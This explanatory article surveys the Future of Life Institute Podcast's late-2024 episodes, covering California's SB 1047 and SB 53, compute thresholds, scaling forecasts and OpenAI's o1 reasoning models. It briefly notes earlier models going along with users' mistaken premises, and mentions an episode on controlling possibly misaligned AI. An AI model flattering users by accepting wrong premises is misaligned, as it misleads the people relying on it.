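# The Future of Life Institute Podcast, July to December 2024: SB 1047 and Reasoning Models

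## What did the podcast publish between July and December 2024?

The Future of Life Institute Podcast is a series of long interviews about powerful technologies and their possible dangers. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is a nonprofit that tries to reduce the risks of global catastrophe and human extinction. It concentrates on AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change, and it makes grants, runs educational outreach and lobbies the United Nations, the US government and the European Union. In AI policy, it is known for the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of guidelines for the field, and for a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Because FLI takes sides in the debates its podcast covers, the guests may not represent the full range of opinion about AI.

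Gus Docker hosts and directs the show. He studied philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen and, according to the *Gus Docker* page of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is active in Effective Altruism Denmark, part of a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. The podcast directory Play Podcasts lists 269 episodes of the show since 2015, totalling about 310 hours, with most episodes lasting between 48 and 90 minutes. In late 2024 Docker interviewed one guest about every two weeks. FLI published each conversation with a short description and timestamped chapters. Seven of the twelve episodes also linked to something the guest or the guest's organisation had produced, such as an essay, a policy plan, a short film or a call for grant applications.

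The episodes on AI are hard to follow without knowing four terms. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the largest models of 2024 had taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train. *Pre-training* is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Language models do this mostly by predicting the next piece of a text. Smaller stages afterwards train the model to follow instructions.

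*AGI*, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and *superintelligence* means AI far more capable than any person at nearly all of them. Neither has an agreed test. The difference matters for policy because someone can want general AI progress without wanting anyone to build a superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Samuel Hammond on why AI Progress is Accelerating* has a chapter on that contrast.

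### The twelve episodes

| Date (2024) | Guest | Position at the time | Length | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Emilia Javorsky | Physician-scientist; director of FLI's Futures programme | 1h 03m | How AI concentrates power |
| 25 July | Mary Robinson | Chair of The Elders; former President of Ireland | 30m | Long-view leadership |
| 9 August | Anousheh Ansari | Chief executive, XPRIZE Foundation | 1h 03m | Innovation prizes |
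| 22 August | Samuel Hammond | Senior economist, Foundation for American Innovation (think tank) | 2h 16m | The pace of AI progress and how governments should respond |
| 12 September | Tom Barnes | Researcher, Founders Pledge (adviser to donors) | 1h 19m | Government preparation and global resilience |
| 27 September | Ryan Greenblatt | Researcher, Redwood Research (AI safety group) | 2h 08m | AI control and timelines |
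| 11 October | Tamay Besiroglu | Associate director, Epoch AI (research group on AI trends) | 1h 30m | Scaling and AI in 2030 |
| 25 October | Andrea Miotti | Founder and executive director, ControlAI (campaign group) | 1h 28m | *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan |
| 8 November | Suzy Shepherd | Filmmaker | 1h 03m | *Writing Doom*, a short film on AI risk |
| 22 November | Connor Leahy | Chief executive, Conjecture (AI safety company) | 1h 58m | Extinction risk from AGI |
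| 5 December | Nathan Labenz | Host of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* | 3h 20m | AI progress since GPT-4 |
| 19 December | Nick Allardice | Chief executive, GiveDirectly (charity) | 1h 09m | AI for cash transfers and disaster forecasts |

The episode lengths come from the Future of Life Institute's feed on Play Podcasts and total nearly nineteen hours. Listings give different lengths for the Leahy episode, but 1 hour 58 minutes is at least consistent with its chapter list, in which the last chapter starts at 1:45:07. The institute's own pages give the same dates as the feed for the Robinson, Ansari, Hammond, Labenz and Allardice episodes. The other seven dates come from the feed.

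Greenblatt discussed how to safely use AI systems that might be misaligned (have aims their developers did not intend), when powerful AI might arrive, and whether to slow down around human-level AI.

Four AI news events took place during or just after this run of episodes. In late August, the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. The podcast was then in a three-week gap between the Hammond episode on 22 August and the Barnes episode on 12 September; all other episodes came 13 to 15 days apart. On the day of the Barnes episode, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, its first model trained to reason through a problem at length before answering (a "reasoning model"). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, two days after the Greenblatt episode. OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1,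 on 20 December, one day after the year's last episode, the Allardice interview.

These dates limit what the guests could have discussed. Hammond spoke before the bill had cleared the legislature, and no guest could have discussed the announcement of o3. At most six episodes, from Besiroglu's onward, could have taken the veto into account. The true number may be lower, since FLI gives no recording dates and an episode can come out some weeks after the conversation.

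### Transcripts and other records

FLI's official pages for these episodes have descriptions and chapter lists but no transcripts. Zencastr, a podcast hosting service, has machine transcripts of at least three episodes, those with Miotti, Labenz and Allardice. The podcast app Metacast advertises a transcript of *Mary Robinson (Former President of Ireland) on Long-View Leadership* (Future of Life Institute, 2024), but its web page for the episode contains only the description.

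The Allardice transcript runs to the end of the conversation but is rough. It labels every block of text "Speaker", whoever is talking, and some blocks run a question and its answer together. GiveDirectly appears as "GIF directly", the poverty line as a "property line" and cash as "cache". Most of these errors are harmless, but where Docker raises the worry that recipients might spend money unwisely, the transcript has "spent on wisely", which is close to the opposite. The general argument is still clear despite such errors, but exact wording, names and figures need to be checked against the audio. The same applies to any machine transcript of the other episodes.

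For episodes without a transcript, the written record consists of the description, the chapter list and whatever work the guest came to discuss. A chapter list is good evidence of which subjects came up and roughly how long the two people spent on each, but not of what the guest said. A linked report or essay gives some of the guest's argument, though the guest may have softened or changed it in conversation. The subject labels in the Future of Life Institute's archive are of limited help, since they place six of the twelve episodes under governance and policy, including the Allardice interview on cash transfers.

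### Long-view leadership, innovation prizes and cash transfers

Three guests worked at some distance from frontier AI, the development of the most capable models. Mary Robinson, President of Ireland from 1990 to 1997, was then chair of The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded. The Elders and FLI had already used the phrase "long-view leadership" in a February 2024 open letter asking world leaders to act on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. The chapter list of the Future of Life Institute's *Mary Robinson (Former President of Ireland) on Long-View Leadership* (2024) shows that her half-hour episode covered eleven topics, including her route to the presidency, gender equality, humour in politics and the barriers to international cooperation. AI risk got a little over three minutes, about the same as climate change, and nuclear war got more than four.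 The chapter list and description alone are not enough to establish more about her view of AI at the time. The Elders have since started a programme on AI and, according to their *ProHuman*, a podcast with FLI and the magazine *Foreign Policy* in which members of the group question AI experts about how to govern the technology.

Anousheh Ansari runs XPRIZE, a foundation that offers large sums to whoever first meets a stated technical goal. Its best-known contest bears her family's name. According to Payload's *Empowering Humanity, with Anousheh Ansari (XPRIZE)*, the Ansaris sponsored a $10 million purse for a privately built, reusable crewed spacecraft that could fly twice within two weeks, and the Mojave Aerospace Ventures team won it in 2004. Ansari flew to the International Space Station in 2006. Such prizes let a sponsor pay for a result without guessing in advance which team will achieve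 it, but competitors bear the cost of failing. The description of the Future of Life Institute's *Anousheh Ansari on Innovation Prizes* (2024) lists the pros and cons of prizes, where they work best and how far they can scale among the episode's topics. About eight and a half minutes went to the $100 million carbon removal prize, which Elon Musk and the Musk Foundation funded, according to MCJ's *Episode 218*. The episode's title mentions AI and quantum computing, but no chapter is named after either. This account relies on the description and chapter list, so it is unclear how much Ansari said about them. By March 2026, XPRIZE had reached 30 prizes and more than $600 million in purses, Fortune (2026) reported. Its newest contest was for films about a future worth living in, and it required a human to drive the writing and filmmaking.

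The middle section of the Future of Life Institute's *Nick Allardice on Using AI to Optimize Cash Transfers and Predict Disasters* is about AI, in the form of fairly modest prediction models. AGI, SB 1047 and reasoning models do not come up. GiveDirectly gives money without conditions to people in extreme poverty, mostly through accounts on basic mobile phones, and Allardice said it had reached more than 1.5 million people. He spent the first 15 minutes defending cash aid, arguing that recipients know better than outsiders what they need and citing trials as support. In a Kenyan experiment, people who received a lump sum did better after three years, on most of the measures GiveDirectly cared about, than people who received the same amount in monthly payments.

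Docker then asked how the charity uses AI, which he considered the core of the interview. GiveDirectly uses it mainly to decide whom to pay. Aid agencies have traditionally relied on census data and government registries, which are often out of date, or on staff who go from door to door and note, for instance, whether a house has a thatched or an iron roof. During the Covid pandemic, GiveDirectly worked with the government of Togo to use phone data instead. A machine learning model estimated each person's likelihood of falling below a poverty threshold from how often they used their phone, for what, at what times of day, and how often they topped up their credit. The team can hold back part of the data and check the model's estimates against it. Allardice said, without giving a figure, that the method was substantially more accurate than the alternatives, and that GiveDirectly adopts such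 tools only when they beat the best existing option on quality or speed.

Docker objected that he would be uneasy if someone used his phone records to work out how rich he was. Allardice replied that in focus groups GiveDirectly held in February 2024, recipients cared most about getting the money fast. Their main privacy worry was that neighbours would learn how they used their phones, and they also worried that the method would miss some people. That last concern seems the most serious, since a model built on phone records cannot assess someone without a phone. GiveDirectly sends field teams to find such people. Docker asked whether data on phone owners could at least support inferences about people without phones, and Allardice said he did not know.

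The other large use is forecasting. GiveDirectly has used flood predictions from Google to send money to communities in Nigeria two or three days before the water was due, so that people could move livestock, strengthen their houses or leave. In Bangladesh, outside academics were comparing households that got cash before a flood with households that got it afterwards, but had no results yet. In an earlier attempt in Mozambique, GiveDirectly paid the communities that a model had picked, but the floods hit others nearby. Docker called this doubly bad, since money had gone to the wrong place and was missing from the right one. Allardice partly agreed, but pointed out that the people paid by mistake were very poor and lived in a region that floods regularly. This is a fair point, since a false alarm wastes little when the aid is cash, but the neighbours who lost their homes still went without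 help.

In the United States, GiveDirectly laid satellite images of hurricane damage over poverty data and offered $1,000 to people in the worst-hit poor areas through Propel, an app for managing public benefits. (Allardice said the storm that struck North Carolina was Hurricane Milton, but it was Helene.) Work on using satellite images to find people displaced by war was only starting.

Allardice said that the amount and quality of data were among the biggest constraints on the whole system, and that models lose accuracy as the world changes unless somebody keeps updating them. His ten-year ambition, which depends more on money than on AI, is to pay everyone in an entire country at once and lift it out of extreme poverty. GiveDirectly had just tried this with about 75,000 people in one sub-district of Malawi. By his account, local output rose almost 40 percent with no inflation because the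 local economy had so much idle capacity. For example, a mechanic with two customers a week can take ten without raising prices. Allardice said he could not promise that the approach would work for a whole country. The forecasting programme has continued. In January 2026, in NVIDIA's *Accelerating Disaster Response with GiveDirectly's Nick Allardice* (2026), he described flood warnings and early payments in Nigeria, Bangladesh and Mozambique.

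## How much did the episodes deal with SB 1047 and regulation?

The podcast spent a fair amount of time on regulation but apparently almost none on SB 1047. No episode title mentions the bill, and no guest came on mainly to discuss it. The Hammond and Labenz episodes both had chapters on government policy, but their chapter headings do not mention the bill. Labenz's governance chapter does not include the words "1047", "Newsom", "Wiener" or "California". Guests in other episodes may have mentioned the bill in passing.

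Other podcasts devoted whole episodes to SB 1047. 80,000 Hours interviewed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, and the legal site Lawfare interviewed State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill. Labenz's own show, *The Cognitive Revolution*, covered it too.

### What the bill would have required

SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The full text is in AGORA's database of AI laws, under *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. No model available in August 2024 reached the threshold, according to Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047* (2024), so the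 bill was aimed at the next generation of models.

SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from an AI doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not.

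Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write its own safety protocol explaining how it would test for critical harm. The developer would have had to follow that protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or even used it internally, except for training and testing.

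Developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report any safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. Cloud companies would have had to identify any customer who bought enough compute to train a covered model.

For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, plus damages. A developer that ignored its protocol without causing harm or imminent danger would have faced a court order at most.

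### Supporters, opponents and the veto

The bill passed the State Senate 32 to 1 and later the Assembly 48 to 16, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *In Support of SB 1047*. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety backed it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Before supporting the bill, Anthropic obtained many of the final amendments, which weakened some of the protections, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047*.

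Opposition also came from outside the big companies. The Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill would harm American innovation, Fortune (2024) reported. Nancy Pelosi, Democrats on the House science committee and the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte also opposed it, according to From the New World's *Need to Know*, a newsletter by an opponent of the bill. Some of the criticism was inaccurate. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, lists mistaken claims about which developers the bill covered, how broadly its "kill switch" requirement applied, and what it meant by perjury.

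In his veto message, Governor Newsom (2024) objected mainly to using size as a stand-in for risk. He wrote that a law limited to the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He accepted that catastrophic risk was a real problem and that California might have to act alone if Congress did not.

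The bill partly met the first objection, since a state agency would have revised the compute figure every year from 2027. But the $100 million test was fixed apart from adjustments for inflation, so the agency could never have covered a cheaper model, however dangerous. The second objection seems weaker. Judging a system by where it is used makes sense for harms such as unfair loan decisions, but someone could steal a model or use it to help make a biological weapon even if the developer had never deployed it in a high-risk setting.

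### FLI's part in the fight

FLI campaigned for the bill. Its outreach team published an explainer on 20 August 2024, while the bill was before the legislature. In September, FLI asked its newsletter readers to take action, and its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, wrote an op-ed for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. FLI also made two videos about the bill's supporters. Its newsletter on the veto, *On SB 1047, Gov. Newsom Caves to Big Tech*, went to more than 43,000 subscribers.

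The day after the veto, Aguirre (2024), in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, called the decision "incredibly disappointing". He argued that the bill only held the largest companies to safety testing they had already promised, and that a disaster could shut down the whole industry. He also said the only reasonable interpretation of the companies' lobbying was that they believed they should be "accountable to no one". This goes too far, because some opponents were concerned about research and small companies, and a company could sincerely support testing but object to the audits and penalties the bill added to voluntary promises.

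The newsletter about the veto also promoted the Barnes and Greenblatt episodes, but described them as conversations about defences against unsafe AI and about AI control, without connecting either to the bill. FLI seems to have run its campaign through its policy and outreach staff and kept the podcast largely separate.

### Hammond on thresholds and open models

The Future of Life Institute's chapter list for the Hammond episode has five minutes on compute thresholds, nearly five on Meta and open source, fourteen on technological change and regime change, nearly five on how governments will react, and nine on whether the US will nationalise AGI companies. There is no transcript, so this account of his views is based on "Ninety-five theses on AI", an essay available from his employer, the Foundation for American Innovation. According to the show notes, the conversation often drew on the essay.

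The essay consists of short assertions, mostly without supporting evidence, but Hammond does give an argument for thresholds. He says that someone can doubt most AI regulation and still want the government to watch the leading labs. He considers training compute an imperfect measure of what a model can do, but a robust and very simple one. He thinks regulating by use or risk often brings far more activity under the rules, as in the EU's AI Act, even though it may sound friendlier to business. He also argues that requiring safety tests and disclosures for training runs above $100 million would not keep new companies out, because the tests would cost little compared with the compute.

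Hammond's argument directly answers Newsom's second objection, although he wrote it before the veto, when the presidential race was still between Trump and Biden. A rule that regulates every high-risk use of AI has to cover hospitals, banks and employers, while a threshold applies to a handful of developers.

Hammond's theses support something close to SB 1047's threshold but count against a state imposing it. His essay never mentions the bill, and it doesn't establish that he supported it. He wanted thresholds only as a temporary measure and thought it unwise to write comprehensive laws while the technology was changing so fast. He also wanted states to modernise their own services and avoid creating "an incompatible patchwork of AI safety regulations". For disclosures from the labs, he preferred the Defense Production Act, a federal law that gives the president powers over industry for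 national defence. But the federal route depended on a willing president or Congress, and the absence of federal legislation was a large part of the case for a California bill.

Hammond had mixed views on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. He thought that no major open model had yet been dangerous and that releasing models such as Meta's Llama 3 had brought immense benefits. He also thought restrictions could slow the spread of defensive tools, and he saw no point in restricting capabilities that are already widespread or cheap to reproduce. But he expected that within two years even many open-source advocates would consider frontier models too dangerous to release openly. Because the most dangerous models would be expensive at first, he concluded that governments should monitor the frontier and mostly leave the rest alone. This conclusion depends heavily on dangerous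 models staying expensive, and a capability that costs $100 million today may be cheap a few years later.

### Hammond on regime change

Hammond thinks that even if a rapid rise in AI capability goes well, it will probably bring down or transform existing states. He argues that the agricultural revolution, the printing press and industrialisation all came with regime change to some degree. Free markets and big government both grew out of industrialisation, so he sees liberal democratic capitalism as a product of particular technologies, and one that may not outlast them. He thinks AI agents with roughly human-level reasoning and planning would be enough to destabilise most American institutions.

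The historical comparison is loose, since those changes played out over generations and had other causes. The argument is more concrete about law enforcement. Legislators write laws assuming that the authorities will catch only some violations. If AI makes monitoring cheap, the same laws become much stricter without anyone voting to change them. A speed limit, for example, is much stricter when a machine enforces it on every car than when police enforce it now and then. Hammond proposes loosening laws broadly as enforcement improves.

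He also fears that giving everyone powerful AI could reduce freedom, because the public would demand constant surveillance after some people used it to do damage. He thinks that to keep up, government needs deep reforms to hiring, procurement and agency structure, and Congress would have to legislate at a pace not seen since Franklin Roosevelt. For the same reason, he opposed extra layers of review for the government's own use of AI. An agency that adopts AI quickly may adapt better, but it may also make more mistakes that affect people's benefits or liberty.

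The essay has no thesis on nationalisation, so Hammond's answer to that chapter's question is unclear. He comes closest when he warns that creating a superintelligence would be "a direct threat to the sovereign", which suggests why a government might want to take control of a company about to build one.

### Labenz on governance

The governance chapter of Future of Life Institute's *Nathan Labenz on the State of AI and Progress since GPT-4* takes up less than five minutes of a very long conversation. Docker says there has been less innovation in governance than in the technology, and asks for Labenz's outlook. Labenz answers that "time is short". He cites a recent piece in which Anthropic gave governments about 18 months to make new rules before they might lose control of the situation. He adds that when he is unsure what to think, he tends to adopt the view of Anthropic's leaders. This weakens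 his argument, since Anthropic is one of the companies the rules would govern.

Labenz had little faith in companies governing themselves. OpenAI had tried an unusual structure, with a nonprofit board in charge, but he thought Sam Altman, its chief executive, was now basically running the company. OpenAI had also dissolved its superintelligence team and replaced it with little more than general assurances. Labenz believed that its leaders sincerely wanted AGI to benefit everyone, but did not know how much risk they would accept to get there. If they privately thought the odds of success were 80 to 20, they might consider the gamble worth taking.

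Labenz therefore wanted the government to do more, though he described himself as "a basically lifelong libertarian". He was not confident it would do anything useful. He thought officials were behind on the technology, and he was increasingly behind himself, despite following AI more or less full-time. Two years earlier he had expected to notice and read anything that really mattered, but now he often had to settle for reading tweets.

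Labenz was also worried about rivalry between the US and China, which he called "pernicious". Altman had once warned against basing arguments on guesses about what China would do, but had since written that the choice was between Western AI and Chinese AI, with no third way. Labenz disliked this, presumably because companies can use a race to justify taking risks.

He proposed no specific law. Two months after Newsom's veto, he discussed governance without mentioning SB 1047, although he was American, wanted government action, and had covered the bill on his own show. He may have thought the bill was settled, or Docker's question may have been too broad to bring it up.

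### How the compute threshold has held up

California passed SB 53, also by Wiener, within Anthropic's 18 months. It became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto of SB 1047. It has the same compute threshold as SB 1047 but much lighter duties. The table uses the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) and takes the penalty from a California State Assembly analysis, which also lists Anthropic as a supporter.

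| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute test | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26, expressly including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Money test | Training cost over $100 million | Developer's revenue over $500 million, for the fullest duties only |
| Release of a risky model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; developer must publish a report |
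| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million |
| Changing the compute test | State agency decides | State department recommends, legislature decides |

Newsom had wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology, but the last row shows that SB 53's threshold is harder to change than the one in SB 1047, which he vetoed.

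Developers were soon building strong models that fell below SB 1047's thresholds for computing power and training cost. In early 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note that the programmer Simon Willison reposted. Those figures would have put it below both thresholds.

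More evidence came in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released data on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, so those models stay below that threshold even under SB 53's broader way of counting. One reply to the post pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

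Under SB 1047, developers would have had almost no duties for a model below the compute threshold. Some of SB 53's duties instead depend on the company. A developer with enough revenue and one model above 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework and cannot make misleading statements about how it follows that framework. But the framework only has to cover models above the threshold. For its other models, the developer does not have to publish a release report, and reporting incidents is voluntary.

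Anthropic now considers a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs too high, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule based only on the 10^26 figure had failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because it believes it trains more efficiently. He also wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

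These figures support Newsom's concern that a threshold could miss dangerous models, though he had in mind small, specialised ones, and the models that fell below the threshold were general-purpose systems from a leading lab. The figures also weaken Hammond's claim that compute is a robust proxy, at least when the threshold is fixed. Lowering it would help only temporarily. If the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third of its previous level each year, for example, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset about two years of progress.

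Even so, the case for thresholds as a first filter is fairly strong. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test, and a simple number saves small companies the cost of finding out whether the law applies to them. The threshold is only needed to determine who must run safety tests, which can then show which models are dangerous. Aguirre made a similarly modest claim in 2024, when he told the Associated Press that operations were one of the best measures available "for now". Including some harmless models is acceptable because needless testing does far less harm than a catastrophe. It therefore makes sense to set the threshold low and also include the largest developers' other models, whatever their compute.

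It is harder to verify which side of the line a model is on. Labs usually keep their training compute secret, and outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's, so a regulator may have to take a company's word for it. SB 53 gives California's Department of Technology until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model, and requires it to favour definitions that people outside the company can check.

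## What did guests say about reasoning models and the pace of progress?

Compute thresholds cover only the computation used to train a model. In September 2024, OpenAI showed that a trained model could also do much better by computing for longer before it answered. Labenz discussed this at length, and judging by the chapter list, Besiroglu did too. Hammond's episode came out three weeks before OpenAI's demonstration, too early to discuss it.

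### How o1 works

Unlike most language models of 2024, which began writing their answer straight away, o1 first writes out a long chain of reasoning, in which it can break a problem into steps, notice mistakes and try another approach. OpenAI taught it to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of giving it examples to copy. According to OpenAI's launch post of 12 September, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1's accuracy rose steadily with the compute used for this training, and also rose with inference-time compute, the calculation the finished model does while working on an answer.

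Researchers call a measured link of this kind a scaling law. The older scaling laws related pre-training compute and data to how well a model predicts text. *o1 a technical primer* describes the new ones as a way to exchange inference-time compute for better decisions. OpenAI's graphs plot compute on a logarithmic scale, which means that each further gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute rather than adding a fixed amount.

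The launch post compared the new models with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. At first, users could try only o1-preview, shown in the middle column.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (hard school mathematics), one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science questions), one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming), percentile among human competitors | 11th | 62nd | 89th |

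The mathematics exam also shows how much computation extra thinking can take. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved an average of 11.1 of the 15 problems. With 1,000 attempts per problem and a learned scoring function to pick the best, it solved 13.9. Solving fewer than three more problems therefore took a thousand times as many attempts, and the extra attempts helped only because the scoring function could pick out good answers.

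The o1 models had other limits. Human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some language tasks, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reported only modest scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

### Hammond before o1

According to the Future of Life Institute's chapter list, the first 24 minutes of the Hammond episode covered three questions: whether AI was plateauing or accelerating, how developers would get AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps), and whether agency and reasoning would emerge. His spoken answers are unknown, but his "Ninety-five theses on AI" addresses the same questions.

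Hammond wrote that progress was accelerating. He thought language models could still improve a lot by getting larger, but that training on human writing would tend towards human-level ability rather than superintelligence, because it rewards a model for imitating people. He thought getting past human reasoning would take other methods, such as reinforcement learning and self-play, in which a system practises against itself. He expected these methods to benefit from more compute as soon as they worked.

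o1 fits this prediction well. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, and the results improved with scale from the start. Hammond was not the only one to expect this, because game-playing systems such as AlphaZero had already matched or beaten human experts by learning from their own games. o1 also suggests an answer to the question of whether reasoning emerges. Some of it came with pre-training, but OpenAI got a large improvement by training for it directly.

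### Besiroglu on the limits to scaling

Besiroglu came on the podcast in October to discuss *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a report that his organisation, Epoch AI, had published in August. This account relies on the report and the episode's chapter list because there is no transcript.

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. By mid-2024 the largest training runs had reached about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and their compute was growing roughly fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate would multiply it by about 4,100 (4^6), to 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, about the same increase as from GPT-2, which could barely write coherent text, to GPT-4.

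The report then estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Why it might bind | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Grid connections and transmission lines take years | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | Advanced packaging and fast memory are scarce | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | Training sets grow faster than the stock of human-made data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
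| Latency | Some calculations have to wait for earlier ones, however many chips there are | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit on larger training runs. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 chips drawing about 1,700 watts each, or 27 megawatts in total. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. All US data centres were drawing about 20 gigawatts on average. A single site might not be able to supply 6 gigawatts, so a developer might have to spread one run over several regions.

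The data estimate is the least reliable. Epoch AI put the text on the indexed web at about 500 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), some 30 times the largest known training set. Developers usually increase model size in step with data, so 30 times the data allows about 900 times the compute, or at most 8 × 10^28 FLOP, which is less than half of the headline figure. The remaining data would have to come from images and video, which Epoch AI admitted might do little for reasoning, or from text written by AI, which it left out of the forecast.

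The report estimated what would be feasible but left open whether anyone would pay for it. The computing cluster for such a run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI pointed out that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so investors could justify spending trillions on AI that could replace much of this labour. But this assumes that larger runs would produce such AI, and estimates of power or chips cannot establish that. Docker and Besiroglu discussed investment and its uncertain returns for 14 minutes.

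### Training compute and thinking time

The longest chapter in the Future of Life Institute's *Tamay Besiroglu on AI in 2030* (2024), at 17 minutes, is on inference-time compute. The Epoch AI report, which came out before o1, had already found that having a model reason step by step took about ten times as much compute per answer and improved the answers about as much as ten times more training compute would have.

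However, a developer pays for training once and for inference every time someone uses the model. For a rare, valuable problem, such as an open question in mathematics, running an existing model for longer is much cheaper than training a new one. For a chatbot that answers millions of easy questions a day, training a better model may be cheaper.

A model could also reason at length to produce high-quality text for training a larger model. Epoch AI estimated that producing the text would cost about as much as training the larger model, roughly doubling the total cost. The method works best when checking an answer is easier than finding one, as in programming, where tests can check the code, and mathematics, where software can catch many errors.

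This helps explain why coding and mathematics were good candidates for early automation. In fields where the checks are poor, data quality might stop improving however much compute a developer uses. Epoch AI also warned of model collapse, in which models trained on too much AI-written material get worse.

### Labenz on the second scaling law

Labenz recorded his interview on 5 November 2024, the day of the US election. He had used o1-preview but not the full o1, which, according to *Test-time compute*, OpenAI released on 5 December, the day the episode came out. He wanted to rebut a common view that little had happened since GPT-4.

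In the Future of Life Institute transcript, Labenz said o1 adds a scaling law for thinking time to the existing one for pre-training. Docker asked why, in that case, he couldn't have ChatGPT think for two hours and produce something brilliant. Labenz suspected that pre-training gives a model its concepts, while thinking time determines how many ways it can combine and test them. A very weak model with unlimited time would be like monkeys at typewriters. It might eventually produce something good, but nobody could wait that long or find it among the rest of the output. At some point a model needs better concepts to make use of more time, so Labenz considered the two kinds of compute complements.

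He presented this as a guess about how the models work. It fits OpenAI's mathematics results, where extra attempts brought quickly diminishing gains. *Slowdown After 2028* takes a similar but more pessimistic view, citing signs that reasoning training mostly draws out abilities the pre-trained model already has. If that is right, better reasoning cannot make up for a slowdown in pre-training, which the essay predicts after 2027–2029, when growth in training compute slows and natural text runs out.

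Labenz had also noticed that o1 sometimes acknowledged his plan but recommended another. Earlier models tended to go along with a user's mistaken premise, which had sent him down unproductive paths when programming. He did not think users could rely on o1 to do this yet.

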